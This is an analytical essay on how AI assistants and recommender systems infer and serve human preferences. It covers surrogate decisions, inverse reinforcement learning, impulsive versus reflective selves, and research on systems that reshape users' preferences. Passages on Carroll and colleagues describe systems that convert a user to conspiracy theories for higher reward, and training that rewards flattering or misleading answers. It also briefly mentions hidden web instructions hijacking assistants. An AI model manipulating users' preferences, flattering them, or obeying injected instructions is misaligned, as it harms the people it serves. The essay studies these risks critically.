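Patients' representatives follow one of two standards. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* explains that under substituted judgment, a representative follows the patient's instructions or, if there are none, predicts what the patient would have decided. Under a best-interests standard, the representative chooses what would be best for the patient. Substituted judgment gives the patient's preferences authority, while a representative deciding by best interests can treat them as evidence of what is best for the patient or as one part of the patient's welfare.

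English law requires anyone who decides for a person unable to decide for herself to act in her best interests, and it gives her own outlook a large place in judging what those are. Under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, decision-makers must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, as far as they can reasonably find them out, and especially anything relevant that she wrote down while she could still decide. They must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced her. The Act doesn't make any of these decisive.

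Suppose Marta develops dementia and moves into a care home. Under substituted judgment, the staff would bring her usual coffee every morning because she would have asked for it. Under the Act, her fifteen years of drinking coffee would be a reason to bring it, but the staff could also consider that it now keeps her awake at night. If she started pushing the cup away, they would have to consider that too.

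Relatives are only fairly good at predicting what patients want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their representatives guessed the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that the review covered 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, mostly about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. The representatives were right 68 percent of the time. Those whom patients had picked themselves did no better than next of kin assigned by law. (Nobody can check whether the patients would still have given the same answers once they were really incapacitated.)

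Earlier conversations about treatment made no significant difference in that review. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make representatives less likely to say that they don't know. Some individual studies were more encouraging. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, found a median accuracy of 71 percent, and one study it covered found that representatives predicted better after listening to the patient discuss his values with a researcher. Perhaps families who talk about treatment often leave out the values that would help them with a case they hadn't foreseen.

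An agent can predict someone's choices accurately without understanding what they want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs of patients and representatives who considered an imaginary stroke. The representatives correctly predicted whether the patient would choose a clot-dissolving drug over no treatment in 96 percent of cases. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have been right in 97.5 percent. A statistic called kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and here it was only 0.18. An assistant that correctly predicts Marta's next bag of coffee every month could know just as little about what she wants.

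Representatives' own wishes also affect their decisions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people deciding for a partner couldn't entirely set their own wishes aside, even when they believed they should respect the partner's. Partly for such reasons, some researchers have proposed software that would predict patients' preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports that 21 of 26 experienced representatives supported the idea, though a common view was that representatives should still decide how to use the predictions. The other five said they wouldn't use such software because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than the patient's preferences.

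### Two explanations for the same purchases

Software that learns from choices usually assumes that people tend to pick what they like better but sometimes slip. In the standard model, the probability of a choice rises with its utility. If Marta chooses between coffees A and B, the probability that she picks A is

*P*(A) = exp(*β* *u*(A)) / [exp(*β* *u*(A)) + exp(*β* *u*(B))],

where *u* is the utility of each coffee and *β* measures how reliably she picks the better one. If *β* is 0, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she hardly ever makes a mistake. The software looks for the utilities that make her actual choices most probable. Computer scientists use the same model for longer sequences of actions, such as a driver's route, and call the task inverse reinforcement learning.

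Suppose both coffees cost €10 a bag, and Marta has bought A every month for three years. Perhaps she likes A better, and a bag of A is worth €14 to her and a bag of B €10. If utility is what a bag is worth to her minus its price, and *β* is 1, the model gives her a 98 percent chance of buying A each month. But perhaps she is indifferent, with each coffee worth €12 to her, and repeats her last purchase 98 percent of the time. After the first bag, a run of 35 more bags of A is equally probable under both explanations.

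Now the price of A rises to €12, while B stays at €10:

| | She likes A | She is indifferent and repeats her last purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she bought A again at the old prices | 98% | 98% |
| Chance that she buys A again at the new prices | 88% | 98% |
| Better purchase for her at the new prices | A, by €2 a bag | B, by €2 a bag |
| Chance that she goes back to A after one bag of B | 88% | 2% |

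The assistant has to buy one or the other, and the record doesn't make either explanation more likely. If it guesses wrong, Marta loses €2 a bag.

An agent that kept watching her shop could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose she buys A six more times at the higher price. Software that uses the standard model will conclude that she likes A a lot. But those six purchases are about twice as probable if she is indifferent, because someone who repeats her last purchase without looking doesn't notice the price. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify the general weakness, which is that the standard model treats people's mistakes as random and so makes wrong inferences about a person who keeps making the same mistake.

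### Why more behaviour isn't enough

The two explanations of Marta's coffee make different predictions, so the right observation could distinguish them, but only because we started with just two. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that if the software considers every possible explanation, no amount of observed behaviour can show what a person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, carelessness and bias. Their theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because one can always choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the rewards are. They also assume that the observer already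 knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation couldn't help.

Scientists often deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this doesn't work here, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- Marta wants nothing at all, and just behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation, and always succeeds.
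- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always fails.

A program that has a description of her behaviour needs little else to write down any of these explanations. A sensible explanation, that she likes coffee, dislikes waste and is sometimes absent-minded, has to specify how absent-minded she is and when. Reversing both her wants and her planner gives an explanation of about the same length, so an agent can't use simplicity even to tell whether she loves coffee or hates it.

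Because of this ambiguity, the software could serve her badly. Whatever it does for her, some possible set of wants would make its loss at least half of the largest loss possible.

Parts of the argument are less secure than the theorem. An explanation's simplicity depends on the computer language used to write it, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one. They conjecture that sensible explanations are always more complicated, citing the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality.

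Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can learn what others want, because they do it every day and often agree. If Marta burns her tongue, nobody supposes that she wanted to. People must therefore share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. The software needs such assumptions too, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions. Bernheim and Rangel's analyst makes one whenever he excludes a choice. The difficulty is that these assumptions vary between cultures, and even in the same person at different times.

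Asking her doesn't avoid the problem entirely, since what she says is behaviour too. The software still has to assume that she mostly knows what she wants and mostly means what she says, but that is much safer than assuming that everything she does serves her wants.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

One possible assumption is that a person has two selves. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user of an online platform as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. After each item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next if the item appealed to it. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave.

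Suppose Marta watches short videos in the evening. Each video she wants to see is worth *v* to her, and the time it takes would be worth *W* if she did something else. After each video there is a probability *q* that she would still like to see more, and a probability *p* that her impulsive self carries on regardless. The average length of her session and her average net benefit are then

length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

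benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first term in each line covers the videos she wants, and the second covers those she watches after she would rather have stopped. If *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, she gains half a point from every wanted video and loses a whole point for every other one:

| Videos on the platform | Wanted | Unwanted | Length of session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
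| At first (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| After a change that makes her want more of them (*q* ≈ 0.93, *p* = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| After a change that makes them harder to stop watching (*q* = 0.9, *p* = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen her session by four videos. If the platform measures only session length, it can't tell whether it has made her better off. If *p* rose to 0.85, her expected benefit would fall below zero and she would stop visiting. The platform would see her watch more and more and then suddenly quit.

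Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company running the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the problem can arise without greed. They compare the platform to a kind host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and refills it. The result is theoretical, since they didn't test the model on people. The model also leaves out habit in both senses used here. In the model, Marta carries on because of the video she has just seen, and years of watching change neither the pull of the videos nor her enjoyment of them.

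Siding with the reflective self is also a normative assumption. It seems right for someone who wishes she had gone to bed. But people can be wrong on reflection too. For example, they may underrate how much they would enjoy seeing a film again. An assistant that always sided with the reflective self could talk Marta out of harmless pleasures.

### Return visits and ratings as further evidence

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Meta, tries to separate impulse from benefit by looking at when people come back. It assumes that both the impulse and the benefit from a visit make later visits more likely, but that the effect of impulse is strong and soon disappears, while the effect of benefit fades slowly.

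Suppose that each visit Marta makes leads on average to 0.4 further visits through impulse and another 0.4 because she found it worthwhile. The impulse effect lasts half a day on average, and the benefit effect lasts ten days. Just after a visit, impulse contributes 20 times as much as benefit to her chance of returning, but three days later benefit contributes about 15 times as much as impulse. If some kinds of video bring people back after three days and others only within the hour, the platform can work out which kind does them good.

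Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, data produced in this way are enough to separate the two effects. In their experiments, recommendations based on estimated benefit served users much better than those based on engagement signals such as clicks and viewing time. But the data were synthetic, so the experiments couldn't show whether real people's impulses fade so quickly.

This assumption looks doubtful for habits. Marta might open an app every morning for years because she always does so on the bus, and the method would treat her return visits as a sign that she benefits. Agarwal and colleagues state that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour, in which someone's visits may have little to do with what she experiences there. The method is therefore better suited to distinguishing a useful app from clickbait than from an app someone opens out of habit.

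Another approach compares what people choose with how they rate it afterwards. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025), each item has an enrichment value (what the user really wants from it) and a temptation value (its immediate appeal). Both affect her choices and her ratings, but Anwar and colleagues assume that enrichment counts for more in her ratings than in her choices.

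Suppose Marta gives enrichment a weight of one quarter when she chooses a programme and three quarters when she rates it, with the remaining weight on temptation. She can watch a documentary with enrichment 8 and temptation 2, or a game show with enrichment 4 and temptation 8. When she is choosing, the documentary scores 3.5 and the game show 7, so she watches the game show. But if she saw both, she would rate the documentary 6.5 and the game show 5. Software that knew the weights could use her choices and ratings to infer the enrichment and temptation of each programme.

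Recommending the most enriching programme may still fail, because Marta doesn't have to watch it. One of the researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* from a DVD rental service and sent it back four months later, unwatched. The platform's recommendation should depend on what the person would do instead. If Marta would otherwise gamble online, with enrichment 0 and temptation 6, gambling scores 4.5, so she would choose it over the documentary. A science programme with enrichment 6 and temptation 5 scores 5.25, so she would watch it, and she would get more from it than from the game show. If she would otherwise be studying for an exam, the platform might do best to offer her nothing tempting. An extra recommendation can also do harm, since adding the game show to the list would draw her away from the science programme.

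Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, and their method gave those users more enrichment than recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. They also used ratings from the film website MovieLens. It doesn't record which films people were offered and turned down, so they had to simulate the clicks. They assumed that temptation has no effect on the ratings, estimated the rest of the model from the data, and then treated the estimates as the truth when comparing the methods. The comparison shows that the method works well if the model describes people accurately, but it doesn't test whether people rate films by what they really want. Some may give a long classic five stars because they think they ought to like it.

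### What platforms learn from reactions

An audit of Twitter by Smitha Milli and colleagues provides better evidence that what people engage with can differ from what they prefer. Anwar and colleagues report that people were more satisfied and had fewer negative feelings when political posts were selected by their stated preferences than when the platform chose posts to maximise engagement. The engagement-based selection also contained more antisocial content. The audit is more informative about people than any of the simulations because real users judged real posts. But the finding concerns political posts, and anger probably plays a larger part in people's reactions to those than in their choice of coffee or films.

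In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) suggests a reason for such results that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. People's quick reactions are more frequent and more consistent than their considered judgments, so they are easier to predict. Software trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly about reactions. Lerman's argument, which she doesn't test with an experiment, would also apply to habits. Marta's next bag of coffee is easy to predict, and a developer who judged an assistant by its predictions would think it understood her well.

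Lerman recommends surveys and other ways of asking people about their longer-term preferences. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, go further and propose recommendation software built on language models. A person could tell it her goals in her own words. The software would keep a description of her preferences that she could read and correct, and would have much less need to record her clicks.

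This would help Marta, who could say "I want to watch less in the evening", which no click can express. Lazar and colleagues list several obstacles, including modelling preferences reliably and stopping hidden instructions in web pages from hijacking the software, but think none looks prohibitive. They also note that only a small minority of people use the controls that platforms already offer, so people may not bother to say what they want. If Marta never corrects the description, the software will still have to fill it in from her behaviour.

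### Gabriel's objections to serving revealed preferences

Suppose the software solved these problems and identified exactly which preferences Marta's behaviour revealed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020), a philosophical discussion of what AI systems should serve, gives three reasons why the software still shouldn't simply satisfy them.

People sometimes prefer things that harm them, out of ignorance, addiction or too little concern for the future. They also have preferences about how other people live. Marta may try hard to get her sister to leave a man Marta disapproves of, but an assistant that saw this in her messages should not help her separate the couple. And some preferences are adaptive, meaning that people formed them by adjusting to disadvantages, so software that served them faithfully would preserve those disadvantages.

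Gabriel adds that, in practice, behaviour shows only what people prefer in situations they meet, so it reveals little about what they would want in an emergency. The families of unconscious patients have the same difficulty, since even thirty years of seeing someone's daily routine doesn't show whether they would want a ventilator.

Correcting the inference helps with the first of these objections but not much with the other two. If Marta fully understands that her sister is happy and still wants the couple to separate, her preference may be informed and entirely her own. Gabriel therefore argues that software needs principles about what it may do to others, as well as knowledge of what its user wants. Choices about coffee, phones and savings mostly affect Marta herself, so an agent can serve her fairly well there by learning more about her preferences.

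### What asking, trials and disruptions cost

In the coffee example, the assistant can ask, "A now costs €2 more than B. Do you want to keep it?" If both explanations are equally likely, guessing will cost Marta €12 a year on average. If her answer is right four times out of five, asking reduces this to €4.80, a saving worth a minute of her time. But if the household buys 300 products, asking about each would take five hours, and a wrong guess about most of them would cost only a few cents. The assistant should save its questions for large sums, purchases that are hard to reverse, and moments when something has changed.

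Her answer can be wrong. She may not have tasted B for years, or she may say what she would like to be true, as people do when they order serious films that they never watch. To check, the assistant could offer her one bag of B and then let her choose. By the figures in the table, she would be about 49 times as likely to go back to A if she likes A as if she is indifferent, and about eight times as likely to stay with B if she is indifferent as if she likes A. The assistant would have to watch her buy A at the higher price for about 19 months to get evidence that strong.

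If she likes A, the trial leaves her €2 worse off for the month, after counting the lower price. A smaller bag would reduce that loss. The assistant learns nothing from the trial, however, if it then reorders B without asking, since she might drink whatever arrives. One bag is also an unfair test of a taste that takes weeks to acquire.

Some wants can't be tested without lasting consequences. Marta can't give one small wedding present as an experiment, because the family who received it would remember.

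A disruption takes no extra effort from the assistant and can reveal a lot, as the strike did for commuters on the London Underground. But the person bears the inconvenience, and the assistant can't choose when it happens. The assistant shouldn't create a disruption by pretending that the shop has run out. Even if it learned something useful about coffee from the lie, Marta could no longer rely on what it told her about prices or her savings.

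For the evening videos, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a milder interruption, in which the platform proposes a break. This delays people who still want to watch by a few seconds and gives those continuing only on impulse a chance to leave. In the example with 14 videos, a break at a random point would interrupt an unwanted video about two times in seven if the videos were hard to stop watching, and never if Marta wanted all of them. If many people leave at the break, the platform learns that long sessions were a poor sign that users benefited.

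Watching Marta without interrupting her takes none of her time, but someone has to keep detailed records of what she does, and she may mind that more than an occasional question.

If she may one day be unable to say what her savings are for, the assistant or her family should ask while she still can. One written sentence from her could settle the question. Her bank statements show that she saved every month for decades, but not whether the money was for care at home, for her sister, or for nothing in particular.

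## What to serve when the agent itself forms the habits

Asking Marta what she wants is less useful if her software assistant has helped to form the answer. Suppose it has bought her coffee, picked her evening programmes and planned her holidays for five years. She has come to like much of what it chose, and has never seen most of what it left out. If she says she is happy with its choices, she is judging them by tastes that developed under its influence. A parent or a village shop can have the same effect, but software can also learn which changes in Marta make her easier to please, without anyone intending it to.

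### A person who changes with the service

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, offer a model of this situation. In the usual model of a learning system, the reward function is fixed, and the system looks for the behaviour with the highest total score. Carroll and colleagues let the function vary with the person's state of mind, *θ*, which covers her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences. An action *aₜ* that takes the world from state *sₜ* to *sₜ₊₁* then has the score

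*R*_θ(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*),

and the same action may also change *θ*. Two states of mind can score one action differently, so the designer has to decide which of them does the scoring.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. The original Bob would score each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the system stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose both Bobs score doing nothing at 0.

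If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, the first showing subtracts 100 points and every later one adds 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. So a system that plans more than two steps ahead gets a higher total by changing Bob, although he would have objected at the start. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to collect clicks over a long period work much like this, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

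The problem doesn't depend on scores as extreme as Bob's. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which the system can make one irreversible change to a person's preferences. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change if her average score would then be higher than it could ever be without it. Suppose Marta's evening programmes give her 6 points a week, and she could learn to get 7 from quiz shows. If she loses 50 points to boredom while learning to like them, the extra point a week makes up the loss after 50 weeks.

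A system that looked only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but short-sighted systems favour clickbait. A misleading headline gets a good score today, and the system ignores the fact that it makes the reader trust later recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Longer planning can therefore prevent one kind of bad influence while making others possible or worthwhile for the system.

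### Holding to the preferences a person started with

Another remedy is to score every step by the preferences Bob had at the beginning. Each showing then counts as −100 however he changes, so the system never converts him. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the same rule keeps him one. Even if he recovered, the system would get its best score by drawing him back in. Relearning his preferences every year might not help, since each year he would say he wanted to stay as he was.

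Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot and its user, Charlie. If the chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought, it may keep encouraging them when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

Holding to someone's first preferences can even change him. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would never start without encouragement, and once he was a poet he would hate it, at a score of −10 points a step. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

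An assistant that keeps updating its picture of its user may still hold her back. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, three researchers at Google DeepMind, model people whose circumstances gradually call for different values. Each person learns from those circumstances, but her assistant also pulls her towards its picture of her, which is partly out of date. In the simplest case, without neighbours or chance events, their equations imply that she ends up lagging behind her circumstances by

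lag = *v*(1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w*.

Here *v* is how fast circumstances change, *w* is how quickly Marta learns from them, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls her, and *λ* is how quickly it updates its picture. Suppose circumstances shift by 1 point a month and Marta closes a tenth of the gap each month. Without an assistant, she lags by 10 points. With an assistant that pulls her with a strength of 0.2, she lags by 50 points if it updates its picture by 5 percent of the difference each month, and by 14 if it updates by half.

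She might not notice. In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of their values is accurate, so her values and that picture can both fall behind her situation while she remains satisfied with the assistant. The model assumes, but does not test, that some set of values suits each situation best and that assistants pull people towards their past.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system that can change the person it serves. The table applies each of them to the original Bob over three steps:

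| Objective | What does the scoring | Total for showing Bob conspiracy theories three times | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His preferences at each step | +100, so the system converts him | Changing people pays if it makes them easier to please |
| Final reward | His preferences at the end | +300, so it converts him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | His preferences at the start | −300, so it leaves him alone | It locks in whatever he began with |
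| Natural shifts reward | The preferences he would have had without the system | −300, so it leaves him alone | It can't help him improve on those preferences, and would still push the reluctant poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | His preferences at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Not allowed | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | His current preferences, one step ahead | −100 on the first step, so it leaves him alone | It favours clickbait and can't plan |
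| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | −300 or +300, depending on the set | The designer has to choose correctly |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences he could come to have, each with a veto | The original Bob vetoes it | Often only inaction passes |

Under the last objective, the system may act only if every version of the person would rate its overall behaviour at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that meet this condition, it looks for one where any alternative that is better for one version of the person is worse for another.

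Six of the objectives can protect the original Bob, but Carroll and colleagues find that all eight either permit unwanted influence in some case or are too cautious to be much use. Final reward is especially worrying, because they think it resembles a common way of training language models. In that training, people compare a model's answers after reading them, so an answer that flatters or misleads its reader can get a better score than an honest one. A myopic assistant is also unsafe, because it could replace Marta's concerts with restaurant meals over four years, since she would have approved each small step when it came.

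These results show that every objective can fail, but not how often each would fail in practice. A ninth formula would not easily solve the problem because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, the same numbers can also describe influence that seems welcome. Suppose a child hates piano practice and would score it at −100. After one lesson she loves it and scores it at +100, but she loses interest again if the lessons stop. Most people would want her teacher to continue, yet a system that uses only these scores has to treat her and Bob alike. If it maximizes real-time reward, the child gets her lessons, but Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist. ParetoUD prevents that change in Bob, but it also cancels the child's lessons.

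The cases may differ partly in what people want their own preferences to be. Marta might ask her assistant to teach her to like opera. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but one day tells it to forget that and order some. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such wishes only indirectly.

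Several of the objectives also compare the system with one that does nothing, and it isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for Marta's assistant. If it stops shopping, she runs out of coffee, and if it repeats her last order, it strengthens her taste for that brand. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence where inaction is hard to define. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a complete theory of how to weigh their past and future selves.

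### Judging influence by role and by reasons

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate, rather than maximise anybody's preferences. A piano teacher's role includes getting pupils to enjoy what they dislike at first, but a news service's role doesn't include turning its readers into conspiracy theorists, so such standards distinguish Bob from the pupil even though their scores are the same. They would also let Marta's shopping assistant offer her samples, but not gradually accustom her to whichever brand paid the highest commission.

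However, a general assistant may shop, teach and entertain, and these roles have conflicting standards. A teacher may insist on another hour of practice, but a shop assistant who was that insistent would lose customers. The standards are also customs, so they may reflect knowledge or only social pressure. Doctors have had centuries to learn what patients need, but software assistants are new, and the companies that sell them would help negotiate their standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they are setting out a research agenda rather than a decisive argument, and their proposal for assistants is philosophical and untested.

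In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that systems should represent the reasons behind a preference as well as the preference itself. Two people may both put their careers before their families, one from ambition and the other under pressure from relatives. A ranking of their preferences would not show this difference, but what Edelman and colleagues call a "thick" model of value would. Such a model would also help a system distinguish a change of mind that the person would endorse from drift or manipulation. One sign that a change is an improvement is that the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. Another is that it reconciles two values that used to conflict. For example, respect for the other person can explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

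The pupil could pass this test by describing what she now hears in a piece of music that used to bore her. But Bob will also say that he has corrected an error, which was trusting the newspapers. A system that records his reasons still has to check whether they are true.

The same paper warns about the written profile of preferences that some researchers want Marta to read and correct. When such a profile grows out of long conversations with an assistant, it is hard to tell what the user would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted. Suppose the assistant remarks that Marta seems to value quiet evenings, she answers "I suppose so", and the assistant writes this down. A year later it may be declining invitations for her because of its own suggestion. A thick model would need to record where each entry came from. Edelman and colleagues point to a few early implementations but describe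 the approach as "still mostly theoretical".

### Limits on how preferences may change

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that designers should govern how a person's preferences change, because systems that people use every day can't avoid affecting that change. It would let a system pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being only within five constraints. Bob's case shows how differently these constraints work.

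*Inner coherence* limits conflict among a person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values. Bob may have less conflict after a thorough conversion than before, so this constraint might not protect him. *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person not regret the result, judged by the preferences they have at the end. Bob has no regrets once converted, so his conversion passes, as it does under final reward.

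*Bounded influence* compares her preferences with those she would have developed under some baseline. Kanwal and Tran limit both the distance at any one time and the sum of the distances over the whole period. A tight enough limit would stop both Bob's conversion and the slow exchange of Marta's concerts, because many small steps add up to a large distance. But the sum counts welcome changes too. If the distance between the two Bobs is 1, a shift of 0.1 that lasts 100 weeks adds as much to the sum as a complete conversion that lasts ten weeks. The designer also has to choose the baseline. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a system with a human tutor, which might allow the piano lessons. They accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

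*Epistemic integrity* forbids a system from making the beliefs behind a preference less accurate. Of the five, it most clearly distinguishes Bob's case from the piano pupil's, if the conspiracy theories are false and the lessons involve no deception. It wouldn't protect Marta from an assistant that gave her an expensive taste in coffee without telling her anything false. *Empowerment under uncertainty* might, because it favours keeping her options open when the system isn't sure what she wants.

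Kanwal and Tran present all this as a sketch. They leave the measures and limits for others to specify, and haven't tested the constraints on people or in a simulation. They also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, which seems sensible, since a website that sells Marta one train ticket a year has little need for a model of how her values develop.

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) examines how recommendations affect a person's authenticity. Brown holds that people are more authentic when they act on desires they want to have and when they understand themselves. He argues that recommender systems frustrate people's wish to be less easily distracted, because the systems respond mainly to behaviour. But they can also help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending shows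 and music with lesbian or bisexual themes.

Such a discovery may rest on a misunderstanding. Brown imagines Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim but keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and starts avoiding her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts only because of where in London she lives. Brown therefore calls for systems that users can control and that explain their recommendations.

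An explanation might have helped the original Bob, who could have learned that he was seeing conspiracy theories because people like him tended to keep watching them. The converted Bob may want to have his new desires, so the first part of Brown's standard no longer counts against them. Brown's argument is also philosophical, and he offers no experiment on whether explanations make people more authentic.

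### Manipulation as a cost that prices leave out

An externality is a cost that one person's action imposes on another and that no price reflects, such as the harm from factory smoke. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) extends the idea to manipulation, in economies where some AI systems are far more capable than the institutions that regulate them. A "manipulation externality" arises when someone's action changes how another person forms her preferences, so that she would now make a different choice among the options she can afford, and no price, payment or rule about rights deals with the change.

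Perrier uses this to qualify a central theorem of welfare economics. Under certain conditions, the theorem implies that a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing money and then letting people trade. Suppose an official wants Marta to have two bags of coffee at €10 each and two concert tickets at €20 each, and gives her the €60 she needs. Before she goes shopping, a seller's assistant changes her tastes, and she now prefers four bags and one ticket, which also cost €60. The same prices and payment no longer produce the outcome the official planned.

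This is a formal result, unlike the proposals about roles, reasons and authenticity, but it follows quite directly from Perrier's definitions. It concerns what markets can deliver rather than what an assistant should serve. Galbraith had a similar worry about wants that production creates, but he questioned whether the output is worth having.

Taxing manipulation as governments tax smoke would bring back the original difficulty, because an official has to know how much harm the manipulation does to set the tax. The original Bob would put the harm at 100 points a showing, while the converted Bob would say he had gained 100. Perrier's framework also allows manipulation to be dealt with through rights. This seems more promising, because a government can forbid a method, as it forbids buying votes, without measuring the harm in each case. But someone must still decide which methods to forbid.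 Perrier treats a change of preferences as harmless if it comes from a person's own "admissible" learning, and it is unclear whether Marta's opera lessons qualify.

### Evidence of changed wants

Much of the evidence on AI influence concerns beliefs. Tomašev and colleagues summarise several studies. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views on policy. Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, given basic demographic information about people, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 percent of the time. In 2024 Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months. (This is Bob's conversion in reverse.)

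A change in belief can change what someone asks for without changing what she ultimately wants, as with Harsanyi's patient Ron and his useless medicine. So these experiments are good evidence that assistants can influence people, but they don't measure whether assistants give people new tastes or goals.

Changes in behaviour are also easy to misread. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compares selections made by AI agents with over 10,000 choices made by 348 people, who picked films, books or podcasts from catalogues of 150 items. It found that using agents made people's choices less distinctive and less varied. This may only mean that the agents were poor at representing unusual tastes. If Marta watched only what such an agent picked, her own taste might become more ordinary over the years, but the study measured selections, not later preferences.

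A platform could mistake a change in its own software for a change in its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a good cause, and users' engagement stayed higher after it ended. The researchers attribute this to the recommender system, which had learned from what people did during the campaign and kept showing them a different mix of content. Someone who saw only the rise might have concluded that the campaign had given people new interests. The fact that Americans keep buying some of their old brands after moving is better evidence of acquired tastes.

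More direct evidence comes from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026). Participants used an AI daily for 28 days and said at the beginning and end whether they would rather discuss personal matters with an AI or a human. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 percent, a net change of roughly 64 people out of about 980. The standardised effect was small (0.12).

A rise over one month could partly reflect other things that happened that month, so the differences between groups are more informative. The researchers assigned participants to personal topics, non-personal topics or open-ended conversation. After allowing for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI at the end were 3.03 times as high with personal topics as with non-personal ones, and 2.25 times as high with open-ended conversation. If 20 percent of people chose AI after non-personal conversations, about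 43 percent of otherwise similar people would choose it after personal ones and 36 percent after open-ended ones. The shift therefore seems to depend on what people talked about, and it occurred even when they hadn't chosen to talk about personal matters.

This is a change in what people said they wanted, but we can't tell from the numbers what kind of change it was. Some participants may have learned that an AI listened better than they expected, as a commuter may learn that another station is quicker. Others may have got used to a companion that is always available and never needs comforting in return, and so become less willing to put up with their friends. Serving the new preference would suit the first group, but it might lead the second group to slowly lose their friendships. The study lasted four weeks, which is too short to see such a loss.

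To separate learning from dependence, researchers could take the assistant away for a while, then offer its former users and a comparison group the same choices. Marta could do something similar by spending a month each year choosing her own coffee, programmes and company without suggestions, and only then deciding what the assistant should go back to doing. She will learn much less from the month if she reads its old recommendations first.
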